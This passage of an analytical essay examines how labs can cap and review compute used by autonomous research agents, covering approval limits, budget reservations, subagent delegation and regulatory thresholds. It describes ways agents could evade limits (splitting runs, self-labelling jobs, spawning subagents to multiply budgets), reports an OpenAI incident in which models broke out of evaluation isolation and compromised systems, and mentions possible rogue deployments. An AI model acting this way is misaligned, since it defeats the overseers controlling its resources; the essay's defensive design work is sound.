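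The rule for related jobs would send many of these sweeps to a person. The agent that runs a 6 GPU-hour pilot and wants to follow it with twenty variants of the same size could start seven of them, bringing the total, including the pilot, to 48 GPU-hours. The eighth would need the project lead's approval.

If all 1,400 small jobs in the example week belonged to sweeps of twenty, the project leads would have 70 more requests to review, or 210 in total, and their review time would rise from 35 hours to 52.5. Agents could choose only the first eight jobs in each sweep on their own, which is 2 percent of the cluster's compute instead of 5 percent. This would be close to requiring approval of plans, with the same delays.

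A lab can set a higher limit for sweeps than for split training runs, because a sweep produces many small models while the jobs in a split run produce one large one. The lab could let agents run sweeps of up to 150 GPU-hours if they declare all the variants beforehand, and keep the 50 GPU-hour limit for runs that continue from a checkpoint. An agent could still get around the lower limit by training several models separately and then merging them. LSU makes departments report items that they buy repeatedly, so that the university can stock them or sign a contract for them. Similarly, a project lead could turn a sweep that agents run every week into a standing plan with its own limit.

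The purchasing rules are too lenient in one respect. Under the Army's rules, a cardholder who buys $6,000 of goods on Monday and another $5,000 on Wednesday hasn't split a purchase if the second request only arrived on Wednesday. Much research proceeds this way, since each result suggests the next experiment. An agent that honestly chose each job after seeing the previous result would never know its full needs in advance, and could keep spending indefinitely without breaking the rule against splitting.

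Adding up related jobs catches some of this, but it misses a long series of unrelated ones. A lab therefore also needs a discretionary budget for the small jobs that agents choose themselves. Every small job would count towards it, whether or not the software linked it to other jobs.

### Who can approve an agent's request

Separating the requester from the approver is harder when an agent submits the request. Suppose a project lead tells an agent to improve a model, and the agent asks for 600 GPU-hours. If the lead approves, the same person has in effect requested and approved the job. The lab should instead treat the person who assigned the work as the requester and send the request to another project lead or the research director for approval. This takes more of other people's time, and the other lead may not understand the experiment as well. One possible compromise, modeled on Purdue's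 two kinds of approval, is for the lead to vouch for the experiment and someone else to check its size and cost.

An agent that can use a project lead's login might approve its own jobs without anyone noticing. Purdue reminds new staff that being able to approve a document in the system doesn't mean they have the authority to do so. With agents, a lab needs to withhold the ability as well as the authority. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a system for agents that spend money, in which any payment outside the set limits goes to a person's own device for approval. Raising a limit requires biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint. Wang says the guarantee is void if the agent has any other way to sign a payment.

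There is an argument for letting one agent approve another's requests, because agents can read code much faster than people and don't get tired after fifty requests. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated classifier also caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. But two copies of the same model may make the same mistake, an agent could start a second agent just to get its approval, and neither agent could be held accountable for the result.

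A sensible rule would let a reviewing agent reject a request or pass it to a person, but not grant one above the requester's limit. The lab would benefit from the automated check, and a mistaken approval by the reviewer wouldn't release any compute.

Sharing out an existing budget is different from approving a larger one. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), authority passes from a person to an agent and then to its subagents, and the limits can only shrink at each step. Under such a rule, an agent with 40 GPU-hours left could give a helper 10 but not 60. Software outside the agents tracks the limits, and the agents can't negotiate them.

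*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegating a task assigns authority and responsibility, and so involves accountability for the outcome. It also points out that in a long chain of delegation, each agent may pass on an instruction without questioning it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that every chain lead back to a person, with a record of what was authorised and under what conditions, not just of which agent delegated to which.

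The person who approved a job above 50 GPU-hours is the obvious one to answer for it. Nobody approves the smaller jobs, so responsibility for them should fall on the manager who set the agents' limit. At Purdue, chief administrative officers keep final responsibility for their units' finances even though other people sign for most purchases. But it would be unfair to blame a project lead for 21 connected jobs that appeared separately among hundreds of others. If the lab wants leads to answer for their agents' total use, it has to show them that total.

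### What agents could do without asking

Suppose nobody else is using the example cluster for a week. The four questions then have these answers for jobs that no person has to approve:

| | Limit per job only | Related jobs added up | Related jobs added up, plus a weekly budget of 8,400 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours before a person looks | 168,000 | 168,000, in unrelated jobs | 8,400 |
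| GPUs at once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Largest job | just under 50 GPU-hours | just under 50 GPU-hours | just under 50 GPU-hours |
| Time until someone looks | no limit | no limit | no limit, unless a person releases each week's budget |

If the only limit were per job, the agents could fill the cluster with 3,500 jobs of 48 GPU-hours each without asking anyone. Those jobs could all be parts of one training run, so the limit on job size wouldn't limit the size of the model. The second column assumes the software recognises every related job.

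The lab would still need a cap on GPUs to stop the agents from using the whole weekly budget in one night. If the cap covered only unapproved jobs, agents could get more GPUs for a larger experiment by asking a project lead.

Small jobs don't need approval, so they might never be reviewed. Purdue's monthly check of purchases up to $1,000 is a reasonable model, but a month is a long time for agents that run 200 jobs a day. A person could instead check 20 randomly chosen small jobs every weekday. At three minutes each, this would take an hour a day and cover about 7 percent of all small jobs. The reviewer would probably miss a single bad job, but would likely notice within a day or two a problem that affected one job in ten.

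## The case for judging jobs by kind instead of size

A reviewer who checks 20 random small jobs a day will mostly see harmless pilots. A lab could instead pick jobs for review by what they do. The argument is that the harm a job can cause depends on things GPU-hours don't measure: which model it runs, what data and credentials it can reach, and what its result feeds into.

Two jobs of 6 GPU-hours each can carry different risks. The first might train a small model on public text, on machines with no internet connection, while the second runs the lab's newest model on a machine that holds an engineer's passwords. Under approval limits that rise with job size, an agent could start both without asking. Under the same limits, the research director would have to review a 2,000 GPU-hour rerun of a published experiment, which may only need a check that it is worth $5,000.

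A small job can also have a large effect through its result. An agent might need only 4 GPU-hours to adapt a grader, a model that scores another model's answers during training. If the lab uses that grader in its largest training run, a flaw in the grader could waste millions of GPU-hours or lead the new model to learn something nobody wanted.

### What 8,400 GPU-hours can buy

Engineers measure the work of training a model in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Suppose each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the advertised peak of NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU. The example group's weekly allowance then comes to

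8,400 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² operations.

A rule of thumb converts this into a model:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, *C* is 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹, or 1.2 × 10²². The agents could therefore train a 10-billion-parameter language model from scratch every week.

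That is a real model, though far behind the frontier. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, reports that early versions of GPT-3 could barely add or multiply until the ability appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10²² operations. The example group would perform that many operations in 12 days.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, follows the same formula with far fewer tokens. Running a model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, but GPUs are less efficient at generating text than at training because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The last two rows below assume a tenth of the training speed.

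| Job | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a 10-billion-parameter model from scratch | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Fine-tune a 10-billion-parameter model | 100 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 |
| Fine-tune a 100-billion-parameter model | 100 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 42 |
| Write text with a 10-billion-parameter model | 100 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 14 |
| Write text with a 100-billion-parameter model | 100 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 139 |

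If each copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second, the agents' 50 GPUs could run 2,000 copies of the smaller model all week, or 200 copies of the larger one.

These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but the first row differs from the others by much more than that. Under the 50 GPU-hour limit for small jobs, an agent would have to ask before training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 billion tokens, which takes about 63 GPU-hours and produces a very weak model. But it could fine-tune a model a hundred times as large without asking. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that fine-tuning can add to a model's capabilities with far less compute than the original training took.

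### The threshold in regulation

Lawmakers also use compute to decide which models need attention, but their thresholds are far higher. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A federal bill, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act*, uses the same threshold.

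At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million GPU-hours, which cost $174 million at $2.50 each. The whole example cluster would need nearly eight years to do them, and the agents, with 5 percent of the cluster, would need about 159.

The threshold is therefore useless as a limit on one agent's jobs. Its purpose is to determine which developers have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating such a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", because compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be.

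California's method of counting compute is more useful to a lab than its 10²⁶ threshold. Under SB 53, a model's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other major change. If an agent spends 42 GPU-hours fine-tuning a model that is already above 10²⁶, the resulting model is also above it. A lab that adds up all the compute used to train a model, as it might to catch split training runs, would send this job to its most senior reviewers. The lab would still be counting GPU-hours, but the total would depend on which model the job changes.

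This count excludes jobs that only run the model, because running a model adds nothing to its training compute. A separate SB 53 rule requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must send the state a summary every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law sets no minimum number of GPU-hours for these duties.

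### Limits that loosen as AI gets cheaper

A fixed limit also allows more work every year. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). For example, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with another less than 18 months later. Costs fell more slowly for games, 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster for mathematics, 16- to 19-fold. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks only roughly represent what AI costs in practice.

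Suppose a lab lets its agents spend $21,000 a week on running models, the price of 8,400 GPU-hours. If prices keep falling at the average rate, the same sum will buy 13 times as much work of the same quality a year from now. To hold the amount of work constant, the lab would have to cut the limit to about $11,000 after one quarter and to $1,600 after a year. Purchasing departments tend to raise their thresholds over time, since a dollar buys less and less of most things. If the lab did the same, the amount of work its agents could buy would grow even faster.

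A limit in GPU-hours should loosen more slowly than one in dollars, because better hardware and competition between sellers explain part of the fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributed a factor of about 3 to better algorithms. For training, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, 8,400 GPU-hours a year from now will do as much as 21,000 do today on the same GPUs.

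New GPUs loosen the limit further. Counting operations instead of hours would adjust for faster chips, but not completely. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 estimate that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same number of operations therefore supports more agents than a year earlier.

The cost of reaching a level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that it fell 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. An ability that requires a research director's budget today might fit within the budget for an agent's small jobs a year from now, when the lab has had only that year to learn what the ability can do. A rule based on the ability itself, such as requiring approval to run any model above a certain score on a hacking test, stays just as strict when prices fall.

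If the lab kept a size limit and cut it every quarter, ordinary research would suffer. Researchers use the savings to try larger models and more variants, and an agent with $1,600 a week could do little of that.

### Harm without a large request

OpenAI's security incident of July 2026 shows that serious harm can begin without a large request for compute. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models broke out of isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and Hugging Face's. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI attributes the incident to missing safeguards and to flaws in how it had trained and tested the models, and doesn't mention anyone approving too much compute.

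How a model was run seems to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI ran these evaluations without some of the protections it uses in its public products. It later built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during such evaluations, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A similar reduction would be hard to get by making the job smaller.

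The amount of compute still mattered. The agents mainly responsible used an extremely large amount of reasoning on their tasks, and some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned longer. A cap on reasoning per task might have stopped some of them earlier. Such a cap limits how long an agent can keep trying, which is different from deciding who may approve a job of a given size.

In May 2026, the evaluation group METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. The two GPUs that the agent in the example requests for a pilot could, on the estimates above, run eight copies of a 100-billion-parameter model.

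### Restricted environments

One kind of rule fixes where particular models may run. After the July incident, OpenAI first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then went through the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the rules that applied by 18 August:

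- Any work with Astra or with models built for cybersecurity, and any other cyber-related work, needs the strictest security.
- Monitoring software must watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- For Astra, the software must watch every use with tools, including ordinary use outside training and tests.

None of these rules specifies a number of GPU-hours, so a two-GPU test of Astra has to meet the same standard as a run on thousands of GPUs.

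But OpenAI also judged jobs by size. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and did smaller training runs first, to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. This makes sense when nobody knows what kind of model a larger run will produce, and the run is partly meant to find out.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring by kind adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. If the example agents used all of their 1,200 GPU-hours a day to run such models, monitoring would use another 240 GPU-hours a day.

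In return, a person may look at a worrying job much sooner than a weekly review would allow. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Agents on 50 GPUs could use about 50 GPU-hours in that hour. If the monitoring doesn't detect the problem, a harmful job that looks normal could run until the next review.

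### Permissions by type of action

Other rules depend on what an agent tries to do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes such rules for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The design assumes an attacker fully controls the agent, for instance through instructions hidden in a log file the agent reads, so protection has to come from software the agent can't change.

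By default, these agents can only read. They send most changes to a person as proposals, and how much they may do alone depends on the environment and the risk of the action. In one example policy, an agent may change how many copies of a program run, but may not reduce the number to zero, delete the program, or touch the parts of the cluster that control everything else.

The policy needs two checks. Ordinary permissions can allow or forbid an agent to change the number of copies, but they can't rule out one particular number, so a second check reads the contents of each request. A lab's scheduler has the same problem with research jobs. Permission to submit jobs covers both a harmless pilot and a job that loads the newest model, so something has to inspect which files, credentials and network connections each job requests.

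Podala Narasimha also recommends that no agent session combine three things without human approval: exposure to text from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and the ability to send information out or change other systems. An agent that reads web pages could then run experiments in a closed environment, but it couldn't also hold the passwords to the lab's model files. The paper doesn't measure how well the design works, and it concerns agents that maintain systems rather than do research.

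For the example lab, rules by kind might look like this:

| What the job does | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Reads logs and past results | nothing |
| Trains a small model from scratch on approved data, with no internet access | nothing, within its budget |
| Runs or fine-tunes a model the lab has already released | monitoring software |
| Runs or fine-tunes the newest unreleased model, or does any cybersecurity work | a restricted environment and a person's approval |
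| Changes data, code or graders that other training runs use | a person's review before the change takes effect |

If ten of the agents' 200 daily jobs fall into the last two rows, reviewing them would take about as long as approving ten plans a day, and the reviewer would see fewer routine requests.

The second row still needs a size limit, so the lab has to choose a number for "small." Without a limit, a week of permitted work on an empty cluster could use 2.4 × 10²³ operations, enough to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens.

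### Where OpenAI's compute went

On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking ability. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, OpenAI reported in September. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about 25 of every 100 GPUs. They lost about 15 of those, while other models gained about 13, so the total fell by only about 2 percent. A manager who tracked total GPU-hours would hardly have noticed when OpenAI restricted what may have been its most dangerous model.

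OpenAI reads the shift as a sign that researchers switched from Astra to other models, and says staff gave similar accounts. The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning work the company analysed, so other causes may have contributed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that the figures measure a restriction inside "one company that wanted it to work". A less committed lab might have seen a smaller fall in Astra's share, or more pressure for exemptions.

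The restriction worked for anyone worried about Astra in particular, with little loss of computing time. The result is less comforting for anyone who hoped to slow research down or reduce unreviewed compute overall, because the GPUs went to models with weaker rules. Whether that was safer depends on those models. The research model behind most of the July incident was not an Astra model.

Agents could make this kind of switch much faster than people. If a job on a restricted model has to wait for approval, an agent can resubmit it with another model within seconds. Often the lab wants this, but it is a problem if the second model is nearly as capable and the lab hasn't restricted it yet. A lab that restricts one model should decide at the same time what may use the freed GPUs. OpenAI made a related choice when it moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

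### When the label is wrong

Defenders of size limits can reply that anyone can count GPU-hours, but classifying a job takes judgment. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists among the advantages of training compute that it is objective, that developers can estimate it before training, and that others can verify it afterwards. Similarly, when California's technology department recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model in the state's law, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

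There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates leave out test runs and fine-tuning. Still, two people with the same scheduler records and the same definition will get the same number, but they may well disagree about whether an experiment on finding bugs in code counts as cybersecurity work.

An agent that labels its own jobs has a reason to choose the label with the shortest wait. Researchers at Ai2 did much the same when they marked every job as high priority, and they didn't need to lie about what the jobs were for. The lab can avoid part of this problem by classifying each job by what it can access instead of how the agent describes it. A job without access to the newest model's files can't load that model, however the agent labels it.

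Judging a job only by which models it accesses can miss some cases. Suppose an approved job has the newest model, which is restricted, write 100 million tokens of solutions to hard problems. A second job then fine-tunes a released model on that text for 4 GPU-hours. The second job never opens the restricted model's files, yet it may give the released model some of the restricted model's abilities. The European Union's AI Act addresses a similar case by counting compute used to generate synthetic training data as training compute. A lab could likewise record which model wrote each dataset and apply that model's restrictions to any job that trains on the text.

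Labels can also be wrong because the people who choose them misjudge the risk. Before July, OpenAI decided what to monitor by the kind of work. It concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and its monitors didn't run on the evaluations in the July incident. OpenAI later concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

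A label can also come too late. Researchers had been running experiments on Astra for weeks before the evidence of 7 August moved the model into a stricter category. OpenAI had learned more about the model, but the experiments were the same. A job's maximum size, by contrast, is known when an agent submits the job.

New models are the hardest to label, because nobody has tested them. The lab could give each one the strictest label of any model whose weights or text went into it, and relax the label once a person has seen the test results. This would keep many harmless models in restricted environments for a while, and researchers would complain about the delay. A model that an agent trains from scratch on ordinary text has no earlier model to inherit a label from. Until someone tests it, its training compute is probably the best available clue to what it can do, so the lab might restrict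 any untested model above 10²² operations. On the example cluster, that is about 6,900 GPU-hours, or just under six days of the agents' normal use.

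## Whether a budget holds when agents start jobs and other agents

A lab that limits its agents to 8,400 GPU-hours a week needs software that continuously tracks how many are left. This is harder with agents than with people, because agents can submit many jobs in the same second and start subagents that submit more. If the software updates its count too late, or treats the same GPU-hours as available to more than one job, the agents can go far over the limit without breaking any rule.

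### Reserving compute before a job runs

Suppose an agent has 100 GPU-hours left and submits ten jobs at once, each of which could use up to 100. The simplest rule allows a job if its maximum is no more than the balance, then subtracts the hours used when the job finishes. All ten jobs pass, because the balance stays at 100 until one of them finishes. If every job uses its maximum, the agent uses 1,000 GPU-hours and its balance falls to −900.

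A lab can prevent this by setting compute aside before a job starts, much as a hotel blocks a sum on a guest's card at check-in:

1. **Check.** The software multiplies the job's GPUs by its time limit and compares the result with the available balance.
2. **Reserve.** If enough is left, the software sets that maximum aside so that no other job can use it.
3. **Run.** The scheduler runs the job and stops it at its time limit.
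4. **Settle.** The software records what the job actually used.
5. **Release.** The rest of the reservation goes back into the balance.

At any moment, the available balance is

*A* = *B* − *S* − *R*

where *B* is the budget, *S* is what finished jobs have used, and *R* is what running jobs have reserved. The first of the ten jobs reserves all 100 GPU-hours, so *A* falls to zero and the software refuses the other nine. If the first job finishes after using 60, the software releases 40, and a job that needs at most 40 can start.

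The software has to check the budget and reserve the job's share in a single operation. If it checks two jobs before reserving anything for either, both can pass even if the budget covers only one. Slurm's "safe" mode follows the same principle by starting a job only if the group has enough time left for it to finish.

Reservations work well for GPU jobs because the time limit caps how much each job can use. The cost of the AI models that the agents run on is harder to predict. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested software that reserves an estimated cost before each call to a model. With the default method, the reservation averaged about six times the actual cost, though the median was 2.5 times. Counting the tokens exactly brought the estimate close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds to each call. Khan's spending guarantee doesn't hold for models that reason before they answer,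 because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the cap on output doesn't limit. Research agents are especially likely to use such models.

Large reservations also leave less of the budget for other jobs. If agents request 24 hours for two-GPU pilots that take three hours, each pilot reserves 48 GPU-hours and uses 6. A daily budget of 1,200 GPU-hours then lets them run 25 pilots at once instead of 200. Agents would therefore have a good reason to request realistic time limits, although a limit that is too short would stop a pilot before it finishes.

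Some large systems don't reserve budget in advance. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that handles requests to AI models from PayPal's staff and applications. The gateway checks the budget before each request and records the cost after the response, so requests sent together could all pass the check against the same balance. The overrun is small if each request costs a few cents, but it could be very large if each request were a week-long training run.

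If the budget check itself fails, PayPal's gateway refuses the request. New budgets first run in "shadow mode", in which the gateway logs errors without blocking anyone. A lab could test its agents' budget the same way to find accounting mistakes before they interrupt research, but it would need another limit during the test.

### Jobs with an unknown outcome

The accounting software can crash just after it sends a job to the cluster. When it restarts, it has a reservation for 100 GPU-hours but no record of whether the job began. If it releases the reservation while the job is running, the agent can use the same 100 GPU-hours again. If it resubmits the job, two copies may run.

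Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, proposes that the system permanently record each action and reserve the resources for it before contacting the outside service. After a crash, the system marks any action without a confirmed result as unknown. It may ask the service for a receipt, if the service supports that, but it must not assume that nothing happened or blindly repeat the action.

A lab's software could similarly give every job a unique name, keep the job's compute reserved after a crash, and look up the name in the scheduler's records. If the records don't show what happened to the job, a person has to decide. Until then, the agent has less compute than it is entitled to, but this is much less harmful than letting it spend the same compute twice.

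Zhang's design also treats a budget and a permission as separate requirements. An agent with 500 GPU-hours left still needs a person's approval to load a restricted model, and that approval doesn't add any GPU-hours.

### Passing a budget to subagents

Suppose a person gives an agent 1,200 GPU-hours and the agent starts ten subagents. If each subagent inherits the parent's limit, the eleven agents can together use 13,200 GPU-hours. If each subagent then starts ten of its own, the total is

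1,200 × (1 + 10 + 100) = 133,200 GPU-hours,

or 111 times what the person approved. No individual agent has exceeded its limit.

This can't happen if the parent has to divide its budget. It could give each of its ten subagents 100 GPU-hours and keep 200, and the total would still be 1,200. The subagents could divide their shares further without changing the total.

When one agent hands work to another, the Python library *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) subtracts the new agent's allowance from the parent's. It tracks tokens, tool calls, and dollars. If the parent has a limit on one of these, the new agent must have a limit on it too. Otherwise, a parent with $50 left could start an agent with no spending limit.

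The rule failed in an early version, 0.0.3, which accepted negative amounts. If a parent with 1,200 units gave a subagent −500, the parent ended up with 1,700. The two balances still added up to 1,200, so checking the total would not have caught the error. The same version also kept running agents whose dollar budget had reached zero. Sikaroudi fixed both errors in version 0.0.4. The paper's experiments test whether agents ask customers for confirmation, not how well the budgets work.

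*Concordat* doesn't count GPU-hours, either. A request to submit a job would count as one tool call whether the job needed 6 GPU-hours or 1,920. A lab could instead deduct each job's price from the dollar budget, but the lab's own software would have to supply that price because the library doesn't include any prices.

The limits that shrink along the chain of delegation in *Bounded Agents* are six ceilings. They cover:

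- the number of levels of delegation
- the total damage the agents could do
- irreversible actions
- the sensitivity of data
- combinations of actions across different domains
- the cost of compute

The ceiling on levels would rule out the second generation of subagents in the example above. A subagent also inherits a record of what its parent has already used, so an agent near its limit can't get more budget by delegating.

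The paper proves that the potential damage can't grow along a chain. But an agent can have several subagents, and a ceiling that shrinks along each chain doesn't limit their total. Suppose a parent has used 10 of its 40 GPU-hours and starts two subagents, each with a ceiling of 40, with 10 already counted as used. Each can use 30 more, so the total can reach 70. To prevent this, the lab has to divide the remaining 30 between them or make both draw on one shared balance.

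Restarting an agent from a saved copy must not restore its old budget. If an agent saves its state with 1,200 GPU-hours left, spends 1,000, and then restarts from that copy, it should have 200 left. When *Agent libOS* restores an agent, it doesn't give back permissions that were withdrawn after the copy was saved. A lab should treat budgets the same way by storing the balance outside the agent.

Dividing a budget among subagents can waste some of it. One subagent may finish with 60 GPU-hours unused while another stops 10 GPU-hours short of a result. The software can return unused amounts to the parent agent, which can hand them out again. If the subagents share a single balance instead, any of them can use what remains, but one can use up all the compute.

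Agents may also divide budgets badly. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes an experiment that compared two ways of dividing a project's budget between agents. In the first, an AI model set the shares directly. In the second, the model estimated how much each extra dollar would improve the quality of each task, and an ordinary algorithm calculated the shares. The second method came closer to the quality an unlimited budget would have bought, and its advantage grew as the budget shrank. An agent running a research project could likewise estimate what each experiment needs and leave the division to a short program.

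### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan's June 2026 paper mainly catalogues cases in which AI agents spent more than their users intended. Khan chose 21 open-source projects for building or running agents, all popular on GitHub. Each project either had a setting for budgets, costs or tokens, or had a public complaint about overspending. Khan then searched the projects' public issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop".

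The search produced 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026. The rest are mostly requests for budget features and gaps that the projects' maintainers acknowledged. Khan gives the causes for all 110 together:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| A program or agent keeps retrying | 27 |
| Costs are missing or hard to see | 22 |
| The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 |
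| Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 |
| The software has no overall budget | 12 |
| Subagents multiply the spending | 11 |
| Settings for the model provider silently disappear | 6 |
| Images and other media inflate the cost | 6 |

A second person who sorted the reports by cause agreed with Khan only moderately, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The catalogue also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched specifically for them. In a separate check of 20 popular agent projects chosen without using budget keywords, 12 had similar reports.

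The sums are small by a lab's standards. The largest confirmed loss was about $2,150, and one user of Anthropic's coding agent spent $235 in four days. But the faults would work the same way on a cluster. In one case the expensive component was the agent's monitor, which sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call. A lab that pays for monitoring out of a separate budget could easily miss that cost.

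Developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two of a report. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented the overrun before at least one user had paid for it.

As a remedy, Khan wrote a budget library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that uses the same value twice. If code reuses a budget that it has already spent or handed to a subagent, the compiler reports an error before the program runs.

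Khan tested the library on the problem of the ten jobs, with subagents drawing on one budget. A Python program with no lock to make the subagents take turns went over the limit in all 30 runs. Three versions written more carefully, including one in Python with a lock, never did. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked as well as the library. The library's advantage is therefore that it catches programmers' mistakes, and a lab that writes its accounting correctly in another language can enforce the limit just as well.

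The library directly addresses only about 12 of the 110 reports, those in which the software had no overall budget. For the others, it limits spending without fixing the underlying problem. An agent stuck in a retry loop would still waste its whole budget before it stopped, so a lab also needs a rule that ends a loop after, say, three identical failures.

The guarantee also works only within one running program, while a lab's agents run on many machines and need a central service to track the balance. It also relies on the model provider to report usage truthfully and keep its prices steady. Some providers leave usage out of their reports. When the figure is missing, the safest response is to charge the full reservation, though this sometimes charges too much.

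### A $6,531 cloud bill

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, billed the operator of an AI agent $6,531.30 after about a day of the agent's work in May 2026. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is the fullest account, written by a network engineer rather than the operator. It quotes the agent's first message to DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. The agent said its user wanted an index of the network and had set a deadline for the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

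According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), an agent decided it needed five machines with 48 processors each, plus other services, to scan a network at high speed. It then reapplied its setup file repeatedly, which created duplicates of everything. Members of the network estimated a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The operator noticed the cost only when the charge reached their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

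The agent in this case didn't need to hide anything, because its key let it rent any machine and no rule limited how many. Reservations wouldn't have helped unless the operator had also set an end time for each machine. A rented machine normally runs until somebody shuts it down, so it has no maximum cost to reserve.

### Hard stops, alerts and late bills

People use "budget" to mean a hard stop, an alert or a bill. A hard stop refuses or ends work that would exceed the limit. An alert notifies somebody while the spending continues, and a bill arrives afterwards. Using one word for all three can give a manager false confidence that spending is capped.

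AWS's budget tool can act automatically, but it relies on billing data that can be 24 hours old. InfoQ notes that AWS records the launch of a machine within minutes, so an alert on launches is much faster than one on spending. A rule that forbids the agent's account from renting large machines stops those launches from happening at all.

On the example cluster, agents that take all 1,000 GPUs use 1,000 GPU-hours every hour. If a person needs half an hour to respond once the information arrives, the delays lead to very different totals:

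| Control | Delay before anyone knows | GPU-hours used before someone stops the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop with reservations | none | no more than the budget |
| Alert when a job starts | 5 minutes | about 580 |
| Alert from billing data | 24 hours | 24,500 |
| Monthly bill | 30 days | 720,500 |

The second row holds only if someone is at work to read the alert. If an alert arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. Monday, the agents can use 64,000 GPU-hours in between. An alert that nobody will read for two days should therefore trigger an automatic stop.

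Large companies can also be slow to notice overspending. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, reported from Amazon's internal metrics that the company spent $1.8 million on a failed project using Anthropic's Claude, exceeding its budget by 860 percent, which implies a budget of roughly $190,000. The project was meant to match information about authors with product listings, and Amazon didn't notice the overrun for five months, according to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026).

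### Stopping a half-finished run

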